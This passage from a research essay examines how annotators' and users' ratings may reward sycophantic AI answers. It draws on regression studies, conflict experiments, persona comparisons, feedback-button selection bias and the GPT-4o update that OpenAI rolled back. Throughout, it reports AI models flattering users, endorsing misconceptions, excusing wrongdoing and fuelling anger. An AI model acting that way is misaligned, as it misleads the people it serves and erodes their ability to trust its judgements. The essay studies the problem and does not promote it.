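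Annotators also still want to seem competent. Wang and colleagues may have strengthened that wish by making them justify each choice, and by recruiting people with relevant degrees or work experience for the scientific and programming prompts. "It points out that the ending explains itself" is a more impressive reason than "It is encouraging." An annotator who can see the fault is therefore likely to favour the frank answer. One who can't may worry about looking ignorant and choose whichever answer sounds more expert.

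Hired annotators can also reward flattery out of kindness to the person who asked the question. Shen's participants stopped favouring flattering articles when the researchers asked them to provide accurate information, but guidance that mentions empathy might encourage annotators to favour flattering answers.

### Pay and checking

Some annotators are too tired to judge every pair carefully. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator judges some pairs carefully and decides the rest as if by coin toss. If η is the share of pairs judged carefully, and p is the probability that a careful annotator would choose the admiring answer, the recorded probability of that choice is ηp + (1 − η)/2. For example, if annotators would choose the admiring answer 30% of the time when careful, but are careful with only half the pairs, the data will show 40%. Carelessness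 of this kind makes any preference look weaker, including one against flattery, but it can't create a preference for flattery.

Annotators' real shortcuts are probably less random than a coin toss. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often have no opinion on the question they are rating and form one on the spot from the cues in front of them. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training process that uses these ratings.) In two datasets, the researchers found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If hurried annotators rely on warmth or confidence as cues, haste will favour flattery, an effect the coin-toss model leaves out.

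Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers by the task and its Upwork freelancers mostly by the hour. Bai and colleagues note that payment by the task gave the Mechanical Turk workers a reason to finish conversations quickly. These workers supplied 80 to 85% of the weekly comparisons from Anthropic's regular team.

Employers check annotators' work, but Liu and colleagues point out that there is usually no correct answer to check a preference against. One substitute is to measure agreement with an expert. OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often they ranked answers as its researchers did, with a rough cutoff of 75%. Annotators selected this way will tend to share the researchers' taste, including their attitude to flattery. Liu and colleagues favour testing whether annotators are consistent with themselves. That would catch annotators who choose at random, but not those who always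 pick the warmer answer.

Agreement among annotators is another common test. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely and threw out the judgements furthest from the rest. This removes one annotator's dislike of slow openings, but not a bias that all the annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives a reason to expect shared biases, since working under the same conditions may push raters in the same direction. If a tight schedule makes everyone skim, everyone may miss the same flaw in a confident answer, and their agreement will make the ratings look reliable.

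Anthropic used few of these methods. Bai and colleagues had workers review one another's conversations, but gave up on agreement as a measure of quality because workers who chose harder subjects scored lower on it. Instead, they selected workers for the quality of their writing.

### Matching the user's beliefs

The best-known evidence that people's ratings reward sycophancy comes from hired annotators. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and tested which qualities in an answer predicted the annotator's choice. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each conversation on 23 qualities, including how truthful, empathetic, authoritative and funny they were, and how well they matched the user's beliefs.

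Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each quality contributes when the others are held equal:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a quality, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are level. Each α is the weight of that quality, estimated from the workers' choices. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50%. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same share as a large reward model trained on the same data.

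No single quality changed the probability that annotators preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest, so between two otherwise equal answers, the one that agreed more with the user would win up to about 56% of the time. This preference is slight, but training can act on it many thousands of times. In some checks in the first version of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), sounding authoritative was a stronger predictor than agreement.

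The regression doesn't isolate sycophancy very well. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so an answer that used metric units for a user who preferred them would count as agreeing. The regression included truthfulness as a separate variable, and workers favoured that too. The 56% therefore applies to pairs of answers that GPT-4 considered equally truthful, where choosing the more agreeable one may do no harm.

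Bhattacharjee and colleagues reanalyzed the same dataset, judging whether each user's claim deserved agreement. Across 18,060 comparisons, annotators chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. This gap of 10.6 points was 14.5 for valid factual claims and 3.4 for moral or interpersonal claims that were plainly wrong. Much of the apparent preference for flattery therefore came from annotators favoring answers that agreed with users who were right.

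### Whose beliefs they were

A more basic limit of the regression is that the workers had written the prompts themselves, so the "user" whose beliefs the answer matched was the person rating it. The result shows that people somewhat favour answers that agree with them, but leaves open whether annotators also favour answers that agree with a stranger.

Most of the tasks that Bai and colleagues suggested to these workers were impersonal, however. Workers could copy an encyclopedia article and ask for a summary, or have the assistant rewrite a Reddit post in the style of a newspaper. When the assistant praised or corrected a text, someone other than the worker had often written it. Bai and colleagues also invited workers to ask for advice and discuss plans and decisions, and the passage on empathy suggests that some did bring personal troubles.

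The same few people also wrote a large share of the conversations, and the researchers discouraged repetition. Bai and colleagues suspected that experienced workers drifted towards esoteric subjects, as one would expect once they had used up the obvious questions about their own lives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' counts are consistent with this. In their sample from this dataset, at most 100 cases involved an unsupported belief about the user, too few for them to report a result.

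The opinions in the conversations were often the workers' own, but their work or character was seldom being judged. So Sharma and colleagues' regression is decent evidence about whether annotators reward answers that share their opinions, but poor evidence about whether they reward praise.

How much outside raters reward agreement with a user depends on how often they share the user's opinion. As a rough illustration, suppose that agreeing with an annotator's own view adds 6 points to an answer's chances and disagreeing subtracts 6. If 80% of annotators share the user's opinion, agreeing with the user gains 3.6 points on average. If half of them share it, agreeing gains nothing. Outside raters would then reward an assistant for agreeing with popular opinions and punish it for agreeing with unpopular ones, whether or not those opinions are true.

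### Convincing answers to mistaken strangers

A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues did use outside raters. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. In one prompt, the user thinks the sun looks yellow from space. The sycophantic answer agrees and says that NASA's cameras have filters that make the sun look white. The other answer says that the Earth's atmosphere makes the sun look yellow by scattering blue light.

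Five crowdworkers compared each such pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false, as measured by the probability Claude 2 assigned to it being true. Sharma and colleagues expected the raters' judgements to be more reliable because the raters weren't the people who held the misconceptions.

The raters may have held some of the same misconceptions. A rater who chose the answer saying the sun is yellow could have always believed it, or could have just been convinced by the story about camera filters. Either way, the recorded choice would be the same, and the rater would not be trying to please the user.

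The experiment also used unusually good sycophantic answers. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Annotators in an ordinary project will seldom see flattery selected from so many candidates, so the experiment is closer to a forecast of what they would face from a very capable and sycophantic assistant.

Sharma and colleagues gave the same choices to the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on the workers' ratings. It usually scored the explained correction higher too, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction was a bare "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", it scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time. The 95% figure is weaker evidence that the model rewards flattery, because a correction without an explanation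 is little use to anyone.

### Which flattery should pay

The flattery most likely to fool outside raters should be confident agreement that they can't check, and the measurements support this prediction. Sharma and colleagues' raters chose false agreement more often as the falsehood became harder to spot, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive text. Because the weakness comes from missing knowledge, it should shrink when annotators know the subject or can look things up.

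Annotators are also likely to reward a courteous tone, because instructions often ask for it and they lose nothing by rewarding it. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the traits that people favoured in several datasets. Annotators for MultiPref, a collection of expert and non-expert judgements, favoured polite answers, as did PRISM's participants, but public arena voters did not appear to. PRISM's participants were rating their own conversations, so outsiders aren't the only people who favour politeness. The preference may have more to do with being paid to judge, or with the subjects discussed.

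*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested sycophancy with 100 queries that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The researchers paired a plain answer to each query with a version rewritten to agree with the user more and validate their assumptions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, whereas AI models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. With 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by about 10 points in either direction, but a strong preference for answers that flatter someone else would have shown up.

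An even split is also to be expected if annotators reward only the opinions they share. People who find modern art lazy might have chosen the agreeable answer and people who love it might have rejected it, leaving an average near 50%. The annotators might equally all have been indifferent. To tell which, researchers would need to ask the raters what they think of modern art. Until they do, the idea that outside raters reward opinions they share remains a prediction, supported only by evidence from people rating answers to their own prompts.

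Annotators can be expected to reward praise least when it is for a stranger's work, conduct or character, since they gain nothing from it and may see the fault it hides. The nearest measurement comes from Community Alignment, whose annotators chose among answers to a mixture of supplied prompts and their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, for unsupported beliefs users held about themselves, the chosen answer was less often the more validating one, by 7.7 points. For mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the gap was 2.3 points in the same direction. Because the prompts were mixed, these results can't be attributed specifically to annotators judging answers to questions that weren't their own.

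Annotators' kindness could still make the prediction wrong. It should matter most when the stranger seems vulnerable and the fault is a matter of taste, as with a beginner's weak story. Annotators in these experiments never compared an admiring review of a stranger's story with a frank one, so we can only guess how often they would choose the admiring one to spare the writer's feelings.

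## What users reward when the answer is about them

An author rating answers about their own story may be motivated by self-enhancement, self-verification or self-assessment. The table shows which answer each motive favours, depending on how good the story is and how good the author thought it was beforehand.

| The story is | The author thinks it is | Self-enhancement | Self-verification | Self-assessment |
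|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | admiring | admiring | admiring |
| weak | good | admiring | admiring | critical |
| weak | weak | admiring | critical | critical |
| good | weak | admiring | critical | admiring |

If the story is good and its author knows it, the author's motive can't be inferred from the rating. In each of the other cases, one of the two choices has only one possible motive. An author who wrongly believes a weak story is good will choose the critical answer only out of self-assessment, and one who knows the story is weak will choose the admiring answer only out of self-enhancement. An author who wrongly believes a good story is weak will choose the critical answer only out of self-verification. Here the critical answer is the sycophantic one, because it agrees with the author beyond what the facts support.

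The predictions for self-assessment assume that the author can tell which answer is more accurate. An author who wants the truth but finds the admiring answer more convincing will choose it in good faith. An author motivated by self-assessment will also favour criticism only when it is informative. "This isn't very good" gives the author nothing to check or fix, so someone hoping to learn might prefer a warm answer that names one real fault.

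The same reasoning applies to conduct. Suppose the author feels guilty about using a friend's divorce in the plot. An author motivated by self-enhancement will prefer to hear that all writers do this, and one motivated by self-verification will prefer an answer that confirms the guilt. One motivated by self-assessment will prefer whichever answer considers the friend's side more carefully. The first two motives are harder to separate when the answer is about an opinion. If the author thinks that magazines only publish people with connections, agreement will both please them and confirm their view.

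Self-assessment should matter more when users can still act on what they learn. For example, a writer can still fix a slow opening in a draft, but can't take back a friend's secret after a magazine has printed it. Users would therefore probably reward criticism of a draft more readily than criticism of something they have already done.

Psychologists have compared the strength of these motives without using AI. In *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process*, Sedikides (1993) had people choose questions to ask themselves about their own traits. Among traits central to their self-image, they chose more revealing questions about the good ones than the bad ones. Sedikides concluded that self-enhancement was the strongest motive, followed by self-verification. *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation* (Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner, 2004)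 also ranked self-enhancement above the other two. Experiments by William Swann and his colleagues suggest an exception. People preferred to hear about their strengths, but when they asked about something they considered a weakness, they looked for unfavourable feedback. So the author may enjoy praise in general but distrust praise for their endings.

### Approval in imagined and real conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people rate an AI that approves of their conduct. They ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. Participants imagined being in a conflict in two of the experiments and discussed a conflict of their own in the third.

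The imagined conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked four posts where the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had excused them. Each participant read one post, imagined having written it, and read a single reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were wrong. GPT-4o produced the disapproving replies by rewriting its approving ones with the forum's arguments, so the two versions had a similar style.

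In the third experiment, 800 participants each spent eight rounds discussing a conflict of their own with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. To recruit participants, they asked 1,713 people whether they had been through something "very similar" to any of four situations, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable, and turned away the 881 who had not (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, first version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*).

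Participants then rated the AI, mostly on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the scores were with the approving AI than with the disapproving one, for the first imagined experiment and for the participants' own conflicts.

| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
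| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Wish to use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

The gain in rated quality was larger in the second imagined experiment, at about 15% among 801 participants. In all three experiments, people gave better ratings to an AI that took their side.

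The gain was no larger when the conflict was real than when it was imagined, which suggests that it didn't come mainly from vanity. This was true even though approval changed people's views of their own conflicts much less than their views of imagined ones. Perhaps people want to win a dispute even when they only imagine being in it. That would be a problem for instructions like OpenAI's, which told contractors to ask which answer they would rather receive.

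The two designs also differ in a way that affects what the ratings mean. In the imagined conflicts, an outside group had already blamed the person whose part the participant was playing, so there was some reason to call the approving reply sycophantic. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts. The researchers had asked for ambiguous ones, and the disapproving AI condemned every participant it replied to. Some of these participants had presumably behaved well. They also knew things about the quarrel that the AI didn't, and when they marked down an unfair condemnation, they were rewarding accuracy.

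Neither design included a neutral AI, so the difference in ratings might come from people disliking condemnation rather than enjoying approval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The dislike can't have been very strong. Ratings were about half a point, or 9%, higher for the approving AI, which implies that people whom the AI had condemned over their own conflicts still rated its answers at about 5 out of 7.

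Each participant also used only one version of the AI, so nobody had to choose between approval and criticism. They were like users who see a single answer with a thumbs-up button under it. The approving AI's replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and participants might have been more critical of it if they could have seen what it left out.

The ratings can't be traced to a single motive either. Many participants described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and Cheng and colleagues found that participants mentioned objectivity about as often with that AI as with the other one. Someone who wants an honest opinion and believes they have received one will rate it highly, so people judging answers about themselves can reward flattery they don't recognise. The experiment with real conflicts also can't separate self-enhancement from self-verification,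 because participants rated how right they had been only after the conversation. Approval both pleased those who had already been sure they were right and confirmed what they believed.

Participants who imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict had no long-held view of how they had behaved in it, so they had less to verify. Their preference for approval is therefore somewhat more likely to reflect self-enhancement, although they may also have been confirming a general belief that they are decent people.

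### Disagreement about opinions, and help with emails

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied AI agreement with people's opinions. They compared four "personas" of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline persona was the model without extra instructions, and the other three each had their own instructions. The objective persona put accuracy first and disagreed when it saw a reason to. The soft-sycophantic persona opened with agreement and raised any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona never told users they were wrong.

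In one study, 200 people talked with a randomly assigned AI persona about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. After each discussion, they rated on five-point scales how respectfully the AI had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted it and how satisfied they were. The objective persona averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. The objective persona also scored lowest on satisfaction, and lower than the baseline on trust.

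However, neither sycophantic persona did reliably better than the baseline, which had the highest average scores for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26). One likely reason is that the baseline was already very agreeable. In separate tests, it sided with a user's stated opinion 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When a user said they really liked a text, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference, versus 90.4% for the hard-sycophantic persona.

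The personas differed much more in how well they stuck to the facts. On a test of common misconceptions in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the baseline finished with 59.6% of its answers correct and the hard-sycophantic persona with 8.7%. Participants in the discussions didn't rate the hard-sycophantic persona lower for this, but people have few chances to notice it in a short conversation about the working week.

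It is also unclear whether participants objected to the objective persona's disagreement or to its manner. It was instructed to be respectful but direct, to skip unnecessary praise and to stop once it had made its point, so it may have seemed curt. Naveed and Fain note that they didn't vary tone and agreement separately. Cheng and colleagues varied them separately in their first experiment with imagined scenarios, and found that friendly wording made no reliable difference to rated quality. That suggests agreement itself matters, though people may dislike a brusque answer more than they like a friendly one.

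The wording of the respect question may have made the gap larger. People probably feel that an AI has treated their viewpoint less respectfully if it has just argued against it. Participants became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. A user who wanted to learn might count that as a benefit, but the questions had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the drop in confidence was justified.

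In a second study, another 198 people each wrote two emails, asked their assigned persona for feedback at least twice and revised the emails themselves. But Naveed and Fain report ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust only for the opinion discussions, so the scores of 3.66 and 4.47 don't show how people rate an AI that criticises their writing.

People using the objective persona added about 15 words to their email drafts on average, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic persona, but an AI grader found no reliable difference in the quality of the finished emails. If blunter feedback didn't produce better emails, even a user interested only in self-assessment and improvement would have had little reason to prefer it. Harder writing tasks might give a different result.

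Both tasks were assigned, but they gave participants different stakes. In the discussions, the researchers chose the topics, but people defended their own opinions. In the email study, participants wrote the words, but the problem was invented, such as a shop sending the wrong headphones, so no real refund was at stake. A writer who has spent a year on a story would probably care more about criticism of it and about whether that criticism was right.

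### Sympathy in requests for advice

Existing preference data avoids some of this artificiality. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, used GPT-4o to find 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets. They then compared raters' preferred and less preferred answers on four behaviours from ELEPHANT, their method for measuring how far an AI protects a user's self-image.

Emotional validation means reassuring or sympathising with the user without criticism. Indirect language means hedging, or offering suggestions instead of instructions. Indirect action means recommending ways to cope with a situation instead of changing it. Accepting the framing means going along with the question's assumptions. For example, a user who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. Giving tips on building confidence accepts the framing, while telling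 the user that their fear is sensible challenges it.

Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language. They were no more likely to recommend indirect action or accept the user's framing. In one example, a user who hated winter asked how to get through it. Several answers offered similar tips, and the rater preferred the only one that began by sympathising.

These results suggest that raters reward a gentle manner more than agreement with what the user assumes. If so, they should rate an answer higher for sympathizing with the author about how nerve-racking it is to send out a story, but not for accepting the author's theory about magazines and connections.

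However, the preferred answers may have been kinder without being less honest. *FIGS* (2026), which describes a newer test of sycophancy, points out that ELEPHANT counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings as validation, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. The finding about framing is also limited, because raters may seldom have had the chance to choose an answer that challenged the user's framing. On another set of advice questions, the AI models tested in ELEPHANT accepted that framing about 90% of the time, and the answers in the preference data may have been similar.

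The three datasets also used different kinds of raters. Of the 1,404 requests, 946 came from PRISM, whose participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers. Another 359 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and 99 came from UltraFeedback, where an AI model had scored the answers. Because the researchers combined the three datasets, we can't attribute the result to people rating answers to their own questions, although those people supplied about two-thirds of the data.

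For PRISM and UltraFeedback, the researchers also compared only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each request. This probably makes the preference for sympathy look stronger than it would in an ordinary pair of answers. They didn't test these datasets for moral approval, the form of flattery studied in the experiments on conflicts, because that part of ELEPHANT requires a crowd's judgment of who was in the wrong.

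Even when raters have a clear preference, training on it may add little to what a model has already learned. Yang and colleagues found that preference training increased sycophancy in only four of their nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

### Users who resent flattery

People often say they don't want flattery. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. Many users also complain when they think an assistant is flattering them.

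Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. One user was exasperated that ChatGPT began every reply to a technical question by praising the question. Another, who was building a startup, deliberately suggested bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others gave it pieces of their own writing whose quality they already knew.

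These users behaved as self-assessment predicts. They made an effort to learn whether the assistant's praise meant anything, and some of them used knowledge that an outside rater wouldn't have. One user had believed in a project because of ChatGPT's encouragement, then lost all motivation after deciding that the encouragement was insincere. The flattery was pleasant at first, so a rating given at the time would have missed the later harm.

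Other users welcomed the same behaviour. People dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem described ChatGPT's validation as a comfort. Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.96% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% expressed negative ones. These figures are rough because the researchers counted words from a list of emotional terms, so a sarcastic "wonderful" could count as praise. People who post on a forum about ChatGPT may also have stronger feelings about it than most users.

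About 8% of the discussion concerned instructions for making ChatGPT less flattering. One user advised asking questions that don't hint at the answer one hopes for. For example, someone who asks whether bananas caused their illness may get an answer that leans towards yes, while asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas gets a more balanced answer. These efforts are evidence that users really want accuracy, because they take more trouble than saying in a survey that truthfulness matters.

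Resentment of flattery may still have little effect on ratings. One user had learned to skip the compliments and start reading where the useful part began, and could easily approve of an answer for that part. Others changed to a different assistant or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Once they leave, they no longer rate the answers that annoyed them, and the remaining ratings come more from people who don't mind. (What users' thumbs record is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

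The complaints and the experiments may also concern different kinds of flattery. Many complaints were about obvious praise, such as calling an ordinary question beautiful. The approving replies in the imagined conflicts gave reasons for taking the participant's side and could pass for an honest judgement. Users may punish flattery only when they recognise it and otherwise reward it, which would fit both sets of results. The older research on ingratiation is consistent with this, since transparent attempts to please tend to work less well.

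This has some experimental support too. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust when the AI was also very friendly, because users found the combination inauthentic. Cheng and colleagues saw a milder version in their first experiment with imagined scenarios. Approval made participants trust the AI's integrity more when its wording was neutral, but friendly wording seems to have removed most of that gain. That estimate is imprecise, and friendly wording didn't reliably reduce the gain in rated quality that came from approval.

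### The motives still to test

Of the three motives, self-enhancement has been tested most directly with AI answers. People who imagined being at fault preferred an AI that excused them, even though an outside group had blamed the person they imagined being. This supports the prediction for conduct, but people might not reward unearned praise for their work as much, particularly for a draft they could still improve.

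The evidence on how users rate answers about themselves is indirect. Users' complaints and workarounds show that some want accurate criticism, and Naveed and Fain's email study gave people criticism of their own writing. But none of these studies had people rate both accurate criticism and undeserved praise of the same piece of their work.

Self-verification's most distinctive prediction, that people who think badly of themselves prefer feedback that agrees with them, is largely untested. If enough people who wrote good endings preferred to hear that their endings were poor, their ratings would reward an assistant for confirming users' unjustified low opinions of themselves.

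Chan and Sengupta's department-store experiment doesn't show what people with a long-held low opinion of their work reward, because its participants had criticised themselves for only a few minutes. To find out, researchers would have to ask writers what they think of their endings before showing them any AI answers, and have an editor judge the endings separately.

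## What feedback buttons record in released assistants

Paid participants rate every answer researchers show them, but users of a released assistant choose when to rate and usually don't. An author whose story the assistant has just called moving can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can also reply or close the window without leaving a rating. The ratings therefore depend on what makes people press a button as well as on what they think of the answer.

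### Who presses, and when

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) notes that users often rate no more than a few percent of a deployed assistant's answers. Those who do are either delighted or, far more often, annoyed that something went wrong. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a rating exists depends partly on what the rating would have been. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, cite one assistant for which only 34% of ratings were positive. A statistical correction put the share of satisfactory answers at 83%, but that figure is an estimate, not a separate measurement.

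Claude's ratings, by contrast, are mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled 563,612 rated interactions from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, and 79.8% had a thumbs-up. This figure covers only interactions that users rated, so it doesn't show what share of all users were satisfied.

The mix of people who press the feedback buttons can also change as an assistant improves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest that when a model fails less often at basic tasks, fewer people complain about failures, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Software's share of rated Claude conversations did fall between late 2024 and late 2025.

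Some answers attract more reactions than others regardless of quality. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying text, which developers can treat as a sign of approval. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they like it. Similarly, the hearts on Meta's assistant cluster in personal and emotional exchanges, so they reveal little about what people thought of its answers on tax.

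A missing button press is hard to interpret. An author who presses nothing may have hated the answer, found it adequate, or loved it and left to submit the work to a magazine. Developers still have to decide how to label these cases. Han and colleagues at Meta labelled every message with a heart as 1 and every other message as 0, so answers that users loved but didn't react to were put in the same class as answers they hated.

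Users usually press a feedback button soon after reading an answer, before they have acted on it. An author whose story is later rejected by five magazines is unlikely to go back and change the rating of the answer that praised it. Reactions also cluster at the end of a conversation, where Han and colleagues found that people often used a heart to end warmly. A heart under "Good luck with the story!" may be thanks for criticism ten messages earlier, but in the training data it counts as a reaction to the farewell.

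### Equal satisfaction, unequal approval

A small difference in how readily people press feedback buttons can make one kind of answer look better than another. Suppose 10,000 authors read an admiring answer, another 10,000 read a frank one, and 80% of each group are satisfied. Satisfied readers of praise press thumbs-up 3% of the time because they are in a good mood. Satisfied readers of criticism do so only 2% of the time because many have left to fix the opening of their draft. Dissatisfied readers in both groups press thumbs-down 4% of the time.

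| Answer | Satisfied readers | Thumbs-up | Dissatisfied readers | Thumbs-down | Recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiring | 8,000 | 240 | 2,000 | 80 | 75% |
| Frank | 8,000 | 160 | 2,000 | 80 | 67% |

The general formula is

recorded approval = su / (su + (1 − s)d)

where s is the share of readers who are satisfied, u is the chance that a satisfied reader presses thumbs-up, and d is the chance that a dissatisfied reader presses thumbs-down. Collecting more ratings wouldn't close the gap. If everybody pressed ten times as often, both percentages would stay the same, because only the ratio of u to d affects them.

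The gap widens if criticism also makes unhappy readers more likely to complain. If 6% of them press thumbs-down instead of 4%, approval of the frank answer drops to 57%. The gap also looks larger if the developer counts a missing rating as a negative one, as Meta did with hearts. The admiring answer then has a success rate of 2.4%, one and a half times the frank answer's 1.6%.

These button-pressing rates are invented, and the real difference could be the reverse. Some users might reward frank criticism more readily because they seldom get it. The recorded ratings can't settle the matter, because the admiring answer would have received the same 240 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down if only 75% of its readers had been satisfied and all readers, satisfied or not, had pressed a button 3.2% of the time.

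Morandi and Viswanathan ran into this problem when they tried to correct for selective pressing. They simulated sparse feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for the truth. Versions of their method without outside information about people's pressing habits missed the true average by 22 to 33 percentage points. When they supplied rough figures for how often users press thumbs-up and how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

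The correction sorts conversations into topics and weights each topic by its share of all conversations. This helps if people rate coding answers more often than recipes. It wouldn't remove a difference in how often people rate admiring and frank answers to the same sort of request, because both would fall under the same topic.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward when training its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

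OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, said that besides flattering users, the model had been validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

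According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including the thumbs reward, better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought adding the thumbs reward was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

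Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared material without real users, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. These tests compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had also used these ratings in training the model, so a bias in who presses the buttons could have affected both the training and the tests.

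Experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them warned that this one felt slightly off. They were OpenAI's own experts rather than hired annotators, and they knew the company's written principles for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy. They presumably wrote their own prompts, but to test the model rather than to get help, so their position was closer to an outside rater's than to an ordinary user's.

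OpenAI released the model because users who tried it approved, despite doubts from testers, who judged it from outside. It later called this the wrong decision, and the testers' doubts turned out to be justified.

But the disagreement was less clear-cut than that suggests. The testers hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Users didn't all agree either, since user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching over the weekend when it decided something was wrong. Perhaps praise that pleases someone in one conversation becomes tiresome over several days, which would fit OpenAI's remark that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

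The case also can't establish that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy. OpenAI released the changes together and published no comparison with a version that lacked only that reward. Users in the A/B test may have liked the better memory or fresher data and tolerated the flattery. OpenAI noted that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Even if the thumbs reward was mainly responsible, the published accounts don't show whether users rewarded praise of themselves, pressed the button more readily when cheerful, or preferred a friendlier style.

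### Approval of conversations that may mislead

Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined the conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, to find out how often Claude might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or did next.

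They distinguished three kinds of distortion potential. Reality distortion potential arises when, for example, the AI confirms a user's suspicion that ordinary technical glitches are part of a conspiracy. Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user lets the AI decide who is a good person or whether a partner is "toxic". Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over personal decisions, such as by having the AI write a whole break-up conversation.

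These categories only partly overlap with sycophancy. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs. But Claude can write a ready-made break-up message for a user without flattering anyone.

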